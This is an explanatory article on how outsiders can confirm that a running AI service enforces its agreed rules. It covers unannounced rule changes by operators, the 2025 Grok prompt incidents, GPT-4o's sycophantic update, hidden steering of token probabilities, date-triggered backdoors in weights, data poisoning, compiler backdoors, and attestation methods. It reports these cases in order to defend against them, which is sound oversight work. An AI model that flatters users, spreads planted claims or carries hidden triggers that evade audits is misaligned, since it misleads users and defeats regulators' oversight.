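# How outsiders can confirm that a running AI system enforces the rules agreed for it

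## How can an operator change an AI system's rules without anyone noticing?

An AI service consists of a trained model and the ordinary software around it, running on computers that one company controls. The company usually publishes rules for the service, such as what it refuses to do and when it must hand a case to a human, and sometimes a customer or regulator has approved those rules first. But the service's behaviour comes from its software, which the company can edit at any time without changing the text of the rules.

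The *operator* runs the AI system and can change its software and settings. An *outside party* is anyone else who wants to confirm which rules are in force, such as a user, customer, auditor or regulator. The *specification* is the set of agreed rules the system must follow, written in ordinary language or code. A *silent amendment* is a change the operator makes to the rules in force without notice and outside the agreed procedure. An employee who makes such a change alone, against company policy, still counts as the operator, because the change affects users in the same way and outsiders can't see who made it.

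Suppose a pharmacy chain runs an assistant that answers questions about medication. Under the specification a regulator approved, a pharmacist must sign off on any advice to take more than 40 milligrams a day of a certain painkiller before the patient sees it. Sign-offs turn out to be slow and expensive, so after some months the operator raises the threshold to 60 but leaves the published rule unchanged. A patient who asks about 30 milligrams still gets an immediate answer, and one who asks about 80 still waits for the pharmacist. The change affects only patients who ask about doses between the two thresholds, and they see a fluent answer with no sign that a pharmacist should have checked it.

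### Where the rules live

The operator could make that change in at least six places.

The *weights* are the billions of numbers that training adjusts to store what the model learns. With further training, the operator could teach the model to treat 60 milligrams as routine. The *system prompt* is text that the operator places before every conversation and that users normally do not see. Changing the rule there is much quicker, because the operator would only have to replace one number. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a prompt change late on a Sunday night removed much of the harm, while the full return to the old weights began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

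A *guardrail* is a separate program that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions against rules. The dose rule would most naturally be a guardrail, written as a line of code that compares a number with a limit. Guardrails can make two products out of one model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity.

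Many services also run several models and choose between them, which is called *routing*. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that could send individual messages in a ChatGPT conversation to a different model when the conversation touched on emotional topics. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed out that the switch was obvious only to users who asked. The pharmacy chain could similarly send dosage questions to a cheaper model with no guardrail attached.

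*Sampling settings* control how an AI system picks the next word of its answer. The language model gives a probability to every possible next word or word fragment (a *token*), and other software picks one according to settings the operator can change. Related settings control how long the model reasons before it answers. In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, although the model was the same.

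*Remote configuration* is the least visible of the six. Programs often fetch values from a server while they run, so that engineers can change those values without reinstalling the program. If the guardrail fetches its dose limit this way, the operator can raise the limit from 40 to 60 without changing the guardrail's code, and an auditor who reads all of that code will find nothing wrong.

### The Grok prompt changes of 2025

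The best-documented cases concern Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also answers posts on the social network X. In February 2025, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" appeared in Grok's system prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". According to eWeek, the company's code reviewers had missed it. An X user known as Wyatt Walls exposed the instruction by posting screenshots of the prompt, according to VentureBeat, and xAI removed it. In Babuschkin's view, the system was working as it should, but it worked only because xAI at that time let anyone read Grok's prompt.

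At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X to make it give a set response on a political topic. Grok then began telling users about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to questions about baseball salaries or a picture of a dog. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the pattern the same day. The broadcaster CNBC reproduced the behaviour, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

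xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, conceded that someone had circumvented the existing code review for prompt changes. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, to add checks so that no employee could edit the prompt without review, and to have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock. It did not name the person, show the altered text or explain how the change had got past review.

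Outsiders discovered the May edit without inspecting the system, because claims about South African politics appeared even in answers to questions about baseball. An instruction to raise those claims only when users asked about South African politics might have lasted much longer.

### Why a published prompt does not show which prompt is running

An operator can publish a chatbot's prompt on GitHub and run a different one, because the server reads its own file and nothing ties that file to the published copy. In July 2025, within two months of xAI starting to publish Grok's prompts, Grok produced a run of antisemitic posts. xAI's explanation quoted an instruction telling the bot it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was nowhere in the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was copying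 prompts to GitHub by hand, and he urged the company to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. That would prevent forgotten updates but do little about a dishonest operator, who also controls the automatic copying.

The prompt also governs only part of the behaviour, though editing it can have a large effect. When the *New York Times* tested Grok through the summer of 2025, prompt edits as short as an instruction to be politically incorrect helped push its answers to the right on more than half the questions, The Decoder reported. But in tests that April, Grok had stopped repeating its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected adjustments to the weights or output probabilities, but the answers could also have drifted because Grok draws on live posts. When someone asked xAI to be open about controls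 other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

Even this weak form of disclosure is uncommon. In 2026 Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

### Unannounced changes at other companies

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes at length a passage about requests for help with building frontier language models. Anthropic said it would make Fable less effective on these requests, using safeguards that would "not be visible to the user". The methods were rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's internal signals to push its behaviour in some direction) and small trained add-ons to the weights. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of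 traffic. Its biology and cybersecurity restrictions, by contrast, openly switched the user to a weaker model.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours and that Anthropic told *Fortune* it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Under the revised system card of 11 June, these requests go to an Opus model too, and Anthropic's apps notify the user.

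This was a borderline silent amendment, because Anthropic did give notice, though in a place where few of the affected users would look. It matters more because it shows that the method works in a commercial product. *Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, explains why that is worrying. An operator can switch such interventions on and off quickly and aim them at a small group or a single person, so they are far easier to hide than a change in the model's training. Claude's published constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, says Claude should be open about any way in which it fails to help. The hidden safeguard worked against that aim, although the document itself did not change. Forethought proposes that companies publish a "system spec" that covers the whole deployment as well as the model.

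Other unannounced changes had no such purpose. OpenAI shipped the April 2025 GPT-4o update without announcing it because it expected the effect to be subtle. The update made the model flatter users, which OpenAI had not intended. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 to three causes. Anthropic had deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, and a dialog in the product explained this. It had also deliberately added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers, but this hurt the quality of the code, and one evaluation later showed a 3% drop. The third cause was a bug in a change meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, after an idle hour. The change instead cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session.

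Only a deliberate change can be a silent amendment, since a fault changes what the system does without anyone deciding on a new rule. Users see worse answers in both cases, so they may not notice that a rule has changed, and an operator caught changing one on purpose can call it a bug. Even Anthropic, with full access to its own systems, at first struggled to tell the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Its own tests did not initially reproduce the problems, and it needed more than a week to find the cause of the caching bug.

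### What testing from outside can and cannot settle

An outside party might keep asking the system questions. In the pharmacy case, that would work if the tester thought to ask about 50 milligrams and the operator did not recognise the tester's account. Testing can show that the system's behaviour has changed, but it cannot in general show what caused the change. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) gives a short proof of this.

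Suppose the model gives each possible next token $w$ a probability $P(w)$, and the operator would prefer some other set of probabilities $Q(w)$. Before the software picks a token, the operator adds a correction $s(w)$ to the model's raw score for it. Raw scores turn into probabilities by exponentiation, so adding to the score multiplies the probability:

$$s(w)=\log\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P(w)\,e^{s(w)}=Q(w)$$

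Suppose the assistant, asked about 50 milligrams, would begin with a referral to the pharmacist 90% of the time and with an approval 10% of the time. If the operator subtracts about 2.2 from the referral's score and adds about 2.2 to the approval's, the proportions swap. A different model, trained to approve 90% of the time, would produce exactly the same answers without the adjustment, so no number of questions can distinguish the two systems. The adjustment works only if the model already gave the operator's preferred tokens some probability.

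Camargo presents this as a limit on what auditors can infer and offers no evidence that any major provider secretly steers its models. Access to token probabilities, open weights or the operator's code would reduce the uncertainty. But a regulator who has only transcripts cannot tell whether the operator changed the model or a setting, and so does not know which one to have the operator restore.

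### Hashes, signatures and proofs

The alternative is evidence about the software itself, and most of it rests on the *hash*, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The widely used function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, and always gives the same result for the same file. Changing 40 to 60 in the pharmacy's rule file flips roughly half the bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash, so two people whose files have the same hash can be confident that the files are identical. A hash does not reveal the file unless the contents are so short or predictable that someone could guess them and hash each guess. An operator can therefore commit to a prompt by publishing its hash while keeping the prompt itself private.

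Camargo proposes a *manifest*, a list of every component that determines how the system behaves, with a hash of each. His version covers the weights, the system prompt, the sources the model retrieves from, any interference with its internal signals or token scores, and the sampling settings. A routing table or a remotely fetched dose limit would need its own entry.

A *digital signature* shows who signed a file. The signer holds two linked keys, one secret and one public. Software combines the secret key with the file's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. If the regulator signs the rule file with 40 in it, the operator cannot alter the file and keep a valid signature. However, the operator can still display the signed file on its website and run a different one.

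The same weakness affects guaranteed safe AI, a much more ambitious framework that David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It aims to prove mathematically that a system is safe, and it has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The specification, here written in formal terms, defines which effects are acceptable. The *proof checker* (called a "verifier" in the paper) checks a proof that the AI meets the specification, given the world model. For the pharmacy assistant, the theorem might be that no advice above 40 milligrams reaches a patient without a pharmacist's approval. The proof applies only to the program it was written for. If the operator then runs a program with the limit raised to 60 milligrams, the theorem is still true of the old program but doesn't cover the one patients are using.

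### Seven things to settle

To confirm that the agreed rule is in force, an outside party has to establish all of the following, because a gap in any one of them would let the pharmacy operator change the rule unnoticed.

1. The published text is the agreed one. The regulator can compare its hash with the one it signed at approval.
2. The operator built the program from the published source. People write source code, a compiler turns it into the program that the machine runs, and the finished program can contain things the source does not.
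3. This machine has loaded this program. The evidence here can come from a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner and can report what was loaded into it.
4. That program handled this request. The chain might keep one honest server for inspectors and another for patients.
5. The version is current. If the limit had once been 60 and the regulator had since lowered it to 40, the old program would still carry a genuine signature. A transparency log, a public record from which nobody can remove entries unnoticed, helps to show what has replaced what.
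6. The program really enforces the rule. The code might compare 40 milligrams with each single dose and never add up the day's total, in which case the right file is running and the rule is still broken.
7. All requests pass through it. If the chain's phone app sends questions straight to the model, the guardrail can be the agreed one, correct and up to date, and never see them.

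## What do a published hash and a reproducible build prove?

Outsiders can use a published hash to check that the published rules are the ones the parties agreed on. They can use a *reproducible build*, a way of compiling software so that anyone starting from the same source gets a bit-for-bit identical program, to check that a program came from the source code the operator published. Outsiders can do both checks without access to the operator's computers, but neither shows which program the operator's servers are running. All the later checks still depend on these two, because proof that a server is running the program with a certain hash is useless to someone who doesn't know what that program does.

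### Fixing one exact text

When the regulator approves the pharmacy assistant's rules, the operator can publish the SHA-256 hash of the approved file. That commits the operator to one text, because a version with 60 milligrams in it would have a different hash. The regulator should keep its own copy of the hash, because an operator who controls the web page can replace both the text and the hash.

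A hash is computed from bytes, and the same text can be stored as different bytes. The SHA-256 hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. With the invisible character that ends a line added, the hash begins 5891b5b5. Windows and Unix mark line endings differently, word processors turn straight quotation marks into curly ones, and Unicode, the standard numbering of the world's characters, allows two ways of storing "é". Pasting a specification from a web page into an email may cause several of these changes, and then the hashes won't match even though the rules are the same.

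The parties have to agree on a byte format before anyone computes a hash, for example plain text in UTF-8 with Unix line endings and no spaces at the ends of lines. Otherwise, harmless formatting differences will change the hash. If that happens every week, checkers will learn to ignore mismatches, and an operator who has changed a rule can blame the formatting. Settings files also need a fixed order for their entries. For JSON, a common settings format, the published scheme RFC 8785 fixes the order, the spacing and the way numbers are written, so that 40 and 40.0 produce the same bytes.

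Hashing a specification fixes the wording of its rules but not their meaning. "More than 40 milligrams a day" could refer to a calendar day or to any 24-hour period, and the operator could switch the guardrail from one reading to the other without changing the specification or its hash, so the guardrail's code needs to be hashed too.

### Committing to a part that stays secret

Operators have reasons to keep some files private. The weights may be worth a lot of money, and an attacker who can read a guardrail's code can look for ways around it. A bare hash is enough to hide the weights, but it may not hide the guardrail's settings. If the settings file contains only a limit from 1 to 1,000, anyone could hash every possible value in well under a second and see which one matches.

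A *salt* prevents this. It is a long random number that the operator joins to the file before hashing. For a file $m$ and a salt $r$, the operator publishes

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means writing one after the other. With a 256-bit salt, trying out dose limits is no use, because the guesser would have to guess the salt as well. To open the commitment, the operator gives $r$ and $m$ to an auditor, who recomputes $c$. The operator can't open it to a different file without finding two inputs that have the same hash. The salt needs a fixed length, since otherwise the operator could shift the boundary and pass off the end of the salt as the beginning of the file.

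Salting can hide from outsiders whether the prompt has changed. If the operator draws a new salt for every release, the published hash changes every time, even if the prompt did not. If the operator reuses the salt, outsiders can see that the prompt changed on a given date, though not how. Reuse is better for catching unannounced changes, but once someone leaks the salt, the guessing attack also works on every later version that uses it. Either way, the hash is no evidence that the prompt is acceptable until somebody outside the company has read the prompt and checked it against the hash.

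### A manifest for the medication assistant

If the pharmacy assistant uses a proof checker and a world model, as in guaranteed safe AI, its manifest (the list of its components and their hashes) might look like this. The hashes are invented and shortened to eight characters.

| Component | Hash with a limit of 40 mg | Hash with a limit of 60 mg |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail code | a91f03c7 | a91f03c7 |
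| Guardrail settings | 5d20be84 | c8f1627a |
| Proof checker | 07e6d1b9 | 07e6d1b9 |
| Serving code, with routing and sampling settings | e4439a50 | e4439a50 |
| Specification | 91c4f72d | 91c4f72d |
| System prompt (salted) | 6b0d58e3 | 6b0d58e3 |
| Weights | f2a7c416 | f2a7c416 |
| World model | 38be90d1 | 38be90d1 |
| Top hash | 3ab6e05f | d47c19a8 |

To get the top hash, the operator lists the components in alphabetical order, each on its own line with its hash, and hashes that list. Raising the limit changes the settings file, which changes its line in the list and therefore the top hash. The specification's hash is the same in both columns, so a regulator who compared only the published rules would find nothing wrong. The top hash also changes when the operator fixes a harmless bug, and comparing the individual lines then shows which component changed.

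If the manifest omits a component, the operator can change that component without changing the published hash. If it omits the serving code (the program that passes questions to the model and the guardrail), the operator could keep the approved guardrail on the disk and stop calling it. Changing an omitted world model would be subtler. Say the painkiller comes in 20-milligram tablets, and the proof shows that no unapproved advice exceeds 40 milligrams a day, given a world model that converts tablets to milligrams. If the operator changes the tablet strength in the world model to 10 milligrams, advice to take four tablets a day counts as 40 milligrams, so the proof still succeeds even though the patient takes 80. More crudely, the operator could replace an omitted proof checker with a program of a line or two that accepts every proof.

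If the guardrail fetches a value while it runs, such as the dose limit, listing that value in the manifest achieves nothing unless the guardrail hashes the fetched file and refuses it if the hash doesn't match. Some data changes too often for this, such as a drug interaction database updated daily. The manifest could instead list the public key of the database's publisher, and the guardrail would accept only updates the publisher has signed. This is a weaker check, because the publisher can still change what the data contains.

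A manifest does not show that it lists every file the system loads. To check this, someone has to read the serving code and confirm that the running program was built from it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules

The exact text of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, is easy to identify. Each recent edition has its own date and web address, including the edition of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced. The GitHub repository for OpenAI's *Model Spec* holds the source text and an archive of released editions going back to February 2025. Git, the version-control software behind GitHub, identifies every saved state of a project by a hash, so OpenAI in effect already publishes a hash of the Spec. Outsiders use the older texts to see what has changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, used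 a comparison document he had commissioned and found many line edits and rearrangements, but the Spec was broadly similar to the old one.

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. The text is available on a web page and as a PDF, Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which has the month on every page. Anthropic calls it a "living document" and has promised to keep an up-to-date version on its website, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude’s behaviour*. Both companies have given up copyright in these documents, so anyone may keep a copy, hash it and republish it.

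Training connects these texts to the running models. Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, and *Claude's new constitution* (2026) warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to it. A manifest could list the hash of the constitution next to the hash of the weights, but an outsider would still have to trust the company that the constitution was used to train those weights.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't always follow its published Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and as a target usually set zero to three months ahead of the models. It gives four reasons why models fall short: training can lag behind a new edition, it can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts the Spec, it can't cover every situation, and models can generalise from it in unintended ways. When OpenAI released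 the October 2026 edition, it said again that its current models did not fully reflect the text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters. So a user who catches ChatGPT breaking the Spec has to rule out these four explanations before suspecting that OpenAI has changed the rules without announcing it, and a hash of the Spec doesn't help rule out any of them.

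The documents also cover less than the product. The Spec is about the model, and OpenAI notes that monitoring, memory and other layers matter too. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) states that the public text may not include every detail, and that OpenAI may insert system messages that developers building on its models don't know about. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* for its general-access models and concedes in it that some specialised models don't fully fit it.

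Some changes to a model cannot be found by comparing editions of the Spec. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spent thinking at two of its settings and, by mistake, at a third, called Extended. It restored Extended on 4 February and described the episode in an entry of that date in its *Model Release Notes*.

A model's name may not identify one set of weights. Developers can request a model from OpenAI by the name "chat-latest", which points to whichever model ChatGPT's paying users currently get. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* recorded another replacement of the model behind that name.

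### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Suppose the pharmacy operator publishes the guardrail's source code, and the regulator reads every line and finds the limit of 40. The operator could still install a program compiled from different source. The regulator could try to catch this by compiling the published source itself and comparing hashes.

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, showed in 1984 that this can fail too. His lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, starts from the fact that the C compiler is itself a C program, which an earlier copy of the compiler turned into machine code. Thompson described adding code to the compiler that recognises the source of Unix's login program and inserts a backdoor, so that login also accepts a password he knows. Anyone reading the compiler's source would notice this code, so he added a second piece that recognises the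 source of the compiler itself and inserts both pieces. He compiled this version once, then deleted both additions from the source. The source was then clean, but the compiled compiler would still put the backdoor into login and both additions into every new copy of itself.

A compiler of this kind could recognise the pharmacy's guardrail and change 40 to 60. The regulator could read the source code of both the guardrail and the compiler and find nothing wrong. If it then rebuilt the guardrail with the same corrupted compiler, its result would match the operator's bit for bit. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

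David A. Wheeler answered this with a method he called *diverse double-compiling*, which he described in a 2005 paper and at greater length in his 2009 doctoral thesis. It requires a second compiler for the same language, preferably from unrelated authors. Here A is the suspect compiler, S is its published source and T is the second compiler.

1. Use T to compile S, which gives a new compiler, B. Its bytes will differ from those of A, because T generates different machine code, but it should behave as S prescribes.
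2. Use B to compile S again, which gives C.
3. Compare C with A.

If compiler A has not been tampered with, it is what its source code S produces when compiled by a compiler that behaves as S prescribes. B, which T built from S, is such a compiler, so C, which B built from S, should be identical to A. If A contains hidden code that isn't in S, C lacks it and the two differ. T can be slow or out of date, and may even have a backdoor of its own, so long as that backdoor doesn't target S. To escape detection, an attacker would have to corrupt both A and T in compatible ways. Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and applied it to GCC, one of the most widely used C compilers. He also used it to detect an attack deliberately planted in a Lisp compiler.

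Comparing the hash of a rebuilt program with the published hash works only if compiling the same source twice gives the same bytes, which is often not the case for ordinary software. A match also shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. If that source contains a backdoor in plain sight, the hashes will still match.

The choice of source files also matters. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. The attacker, who had become a maintainer, had added a script that activated the backdoor to the release archives but not to the public repository. Rebuilding the tool from those archives would have reproduced the backdoor. The operator therefore has to publish a hash of the source too, and the regulator has to review the files that match it.

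### Getting two builds to match

Most differences between two builds of the same source have ordinary causes. Many programs embed the date and time of compilation. Build tools that support the convention can instead read a fixed date, usually that of the last change to the source, from a variable called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. Different machines may also list the files in a folder in different orders, and the compiler or archiving tool then processes them in that order, so the build script has to sort them first. Compilers also record the folder that holds the source, so a program built in Alice's home folder differs from one built in Bob's. This can be fixed by building in the same folder everywhere or by using a compiler option that replaces the path with a neutral one.

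Compiler versions are harder to handle, since a newer compiler often generates different and better machine code. The builder has to record the exact version of the compiler and of every library, and anyone rebuilding has to install the same ones. Debian, a large volunteer-run version of Linux, lists these versions in a file that goes with each build. Language settings, random numbers that build tools use internally and the order in which parallel tasks finish can also cause differences.

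Debian has worked on reproducible builds since 2013 and is the best evidence that they are possible at scale. When it released Debian 9 in 2017, it said that over 90% of its source packages would build identically. Such test figures come from building each package twice under deliberately different conditions, which shows that a package can be reproduced but not that anyone has reproduced the copy users download. A newer service, reproduce.debian.net, rebuilds the packages Debian distributes and compares the results with the originals. Debian 13, released in August 2025, offers a tool that reports which packages on a user's computer have been reproduced.

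The pharmacy's guardrail, a small program that compares numbers, would be easy to reproduce. The serving code is harder because it relies on NVIDIA's libraries for graphics processors (GPUs), which are largely closed source. An outsider can check that the operator has the same copy of the closed-source parts as everyone else, but can't rebuild them. If the operator wants to keep its own source private, an auditor could do the rebuild confidentially and publish the resulting hash, but the public would have to trust the auditor.

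### Signed records of a build

*Build provenance* is an easier alternative. The service that compiles the program also signs a statement about the build, for example one that gives the program's hash, the source code's hash, and the tools used. Nobody has to repeat the build, so it doesn't need to be reproducible.

Three open projects supply most of the standards and tools for this. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines what the statement should contain and grades how well the build service is protected. Its first level requires only that a statement exist, while its third also requires that the build steps be unable to reach the signing key. in-toto links statements across several steps, so that someone can check that the expected parties did the expected things in the right order. Sigstore issues signing credentials, checks signatures and records them in a public log.

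A signed statement is only as trustworthy as its signer. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders in the company's build system inserted malicious code while it was compiling the network-management software. The source repository stayed clean, SolarWinds signed the compiled software, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. An infected build service could also have signed a provenance statement naming the clean source. Rebuilding the clean source independently would have given a different hash. In the pharmacy case, if the operator runs the build service itself, its statement is little more than a signed promise. A statement from an outside company's build service is stronger evidence, because the operator would need that company's help to lie.

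### Weights have an identity but no checkable origin

Everything so far applies to the software around the model. The model's weights come from training, which outsiders can't practically repeat. Training a large model takes thousands of processors for weeks or months. The data may be private or copyrighted, and the result depends on random choices and on the order in which processors finish their work.

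Training can be repeated exactly on a small scale. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the trainer compute at higher precision than the final result needed, round after each intermediate step, and record the rounding decisions that could go either way. An auditor who followed the record got exactly the same weights on a different type of GPU. The model was GPT-2, which has 117 million weights. Leading models are thousands of times larger, and the auditor would still have to do as much computing as the trainer did.

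Comparing hashes is very useful for detecting unannounced changes to a model. If the regulator tested weights with a certain hash, and later evidence shows the same hash on the operator's servers, nobody has retrained the model in between. The OpenSSF Model Signing project, run by an industry group for open-source security, provides a standard way to sign model files so that users can make this comparison.

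*Quantization* complicates hash checks. The operator stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model costs less to run, and the compressed copy has an entirely different hash from the original, although it is meant to behave almost the same. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a signed record of this step. It lists the hash of each layer before and after compression, along with the size of the rounding errors, and an unusually large error in one layer may be a sign of tampering. The proposal is a single-author draft submitted to the body that sets internet standards, and it was due to lapse on 2 October 2026 unless renewed. It is simpler for the regulator to test and approve the compressed copy.

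But showing that the running files match the approved ones can't rule out hidden behaviour planted in the weights before approval. A developer could train the model to apply the limit of 40 until a certain date and 60 afterwards. Many system prompts include the current date, which could trigger the switch. The limit would change while the files stayed the same, so every hash would still match. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) makes the general point that integrity checks alone can't rule out backdoors. Wheeler's method has no equivalent here, because nobody has a readable source for the weights to compile a second time.

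A record of how the weights were produced is still needed. Tan and colleagues propose that developers sign claims about the data, code, software versions and settings used in a training run, and tie each claim to the hash of the resulting model. Before anyone deploys the model, a program would verify the claims and then admit the model, set it aside for human review or block it. The program would also check the file format, because some common formats for weights can run hidden code when a program loads them. Their paper describes the design and a plan for testing it, but reports no experiments.

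*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) goes further and describes a system, already built, that runs each stage of a model's development inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor. A program there hashes everything that goes into and comes out of the stage, and when the stage ends it signs a record of those hashes and the operations performed. Each record also includes the hashes of its inputs' records, so someone holding the finished weights can trace them back, stage by stage, to the original data. A log stores the records and the expected hashes.

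Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype on further training of two models, BERT and a tool for ranking search results, and found that it added less than 8% to the training time. Both models are tiny compared with those behind current chatbots. The prototype also relied on Intel processors, and GPU support was still patchy. The design doesn't require trust in the company that produces the model, which is what a regulator would want. But it assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that whoever runs the log is honest, and it doesn't cover physical attacks on the machines.

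Even a perfect record of this kind would show only that a certain dataset went into a certain training run. Someone would still have to inspect the data, because a small part of it can do a lot of harm. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model, whatever its size.

### Identical weights can give different answers

If the weights are public, an outsider might hope to skip all this by running them at home and comparing answers with the operator's service. Random sampling is one obstacle, but the operator could switch it off by always taking the most probable token. The answers can still differ, because computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of an addition matters. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

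$$(10^{20} - 10^{20}) + 1 = 1 \qquad\text{but}\qquad 10^{20} + (-10^{20} + 1) = 0$$

because adding 1 to a number that large changes nothing. A GPU adds up millions of numbers for each token, and it may group them differently depending on how many other users' requests it is processing at the same time. The resulting errors are minute. Now and then, though, two tokens are almost equally probable and the error decides between them, and after that the two answers go separate ways.

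Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the team rewrote the calculations so that the number of simultaneous requests no longer affected the output, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

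So a single answer that differs from the answer given by the outsider's own copy is no evidence that the operator has swapped the model. The outsider would need to compare many answers statistically, or the operator would have to accept the slower calculations and list the GPU type and library versions in the manifest. If the weights are private, as they probably would be for the model the pharmacy chain uses, the outsider has no copy to run. The outsider then needs the operator's machine to report which files it has loaded, in a form the operator can't fake.

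## How does remote attestation show what code a machine is running?

In *remote attestation*, a machine's hardware signs a *measurement*, the hash of the software the machine has loaded, so that someone far away can check it. An operator who modifies a program can also modify what it reports about itself, so the measurement has to come from a component that the operator's software can't rewrite, and the signing key has to stay where the operator can't copy it.

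### Measured boot

The longest-established form of remote attestation uses the *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small security chip found in most business computers. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that the chip's designers wanted it to add at most a dollar to the price of a PC, so they made it passive, responding only to commands from the machine's software.

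The chip contains registers, each just large enough for one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only *extend* the register, which means giving the chip a new hash to mix with the old value. The rule comes from the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the industry specification for the chip. Applied to the hash of a software component, it is

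$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{component}))$$

In a *measured boot*, each program hashes the next one and extends a register with the result before starting it. Take a simplified pharmacy server on which write-protected startup code launches the firmware $F$, which launches the operating system $K$, which launches the guardrail $G$. The register begins at zero and goes through three values:

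$$R_1 = H(0 \,\|\, H(F)) \qquad R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, H(K)) \qquad R_3 = H(R_2 \,\|\, H(G))$$

A regulator who has the approved versions of all three programs can calculate $R_3$ in advance. Suppose the operator replaces $G$ with $G'$, in which the limit is 60 milligrams. The operating system hashes $G'$ before starting it, so the register then holds $R_3' = H(R_2 \,\|\, H(G'))$. Once $G'$ is running, it can extend the register again, but it can't undo the last step. To restore the approved value, it would need some $x$ for which $H(R_3' \,\|\, x) = R_3$, and nobody knows a practical way to find one.

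The order in which programs started can't be faked either. If $K$ had started before $F$, the register would hold $H(H(0 \,\|\, H(K)) \,\|\, H(F))$ instead of $R_2$. The order matters because a program that starts early can interfere with everything that starts after it.

An operator might also alter $K$ so that it extends the register with the hash of $G$ and then starts $G'$. But the firmware records the altered $K$ before $K$ runs. Likewise, the startup code records the firmware before the firmware runs. Nothing measures the startup code, so it has to be write-protected. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts, and then the startup code runs first again.

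Real machines load many more than three components. strongSwan's *PCR Boot Events*, documentation for an open-source networking program, shows the log of an Ubuntu computer that made 136 entries in its registers while starting up. The log sits in ordinary storage, where the operator could edit it. A checker therefore applies the extension rule to every entry in turn and compares the result with the register values the chip signed. If anyone has changed an entry, the two won't match.

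Measured boot records what starts but doesn't stop a modified program from starting, so somebody has to read the record and act on it. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that attestation adds nothing to security if its results go into a log that nobody checks.

### Trusted execution environments

Measured boot has two drawbacks for an outsider who doesn't trust the operator. The record covers the whole machine, so every driver update changes it. The operator also owns the machine and may be able to alter a program in memory after the chip has recorded it.

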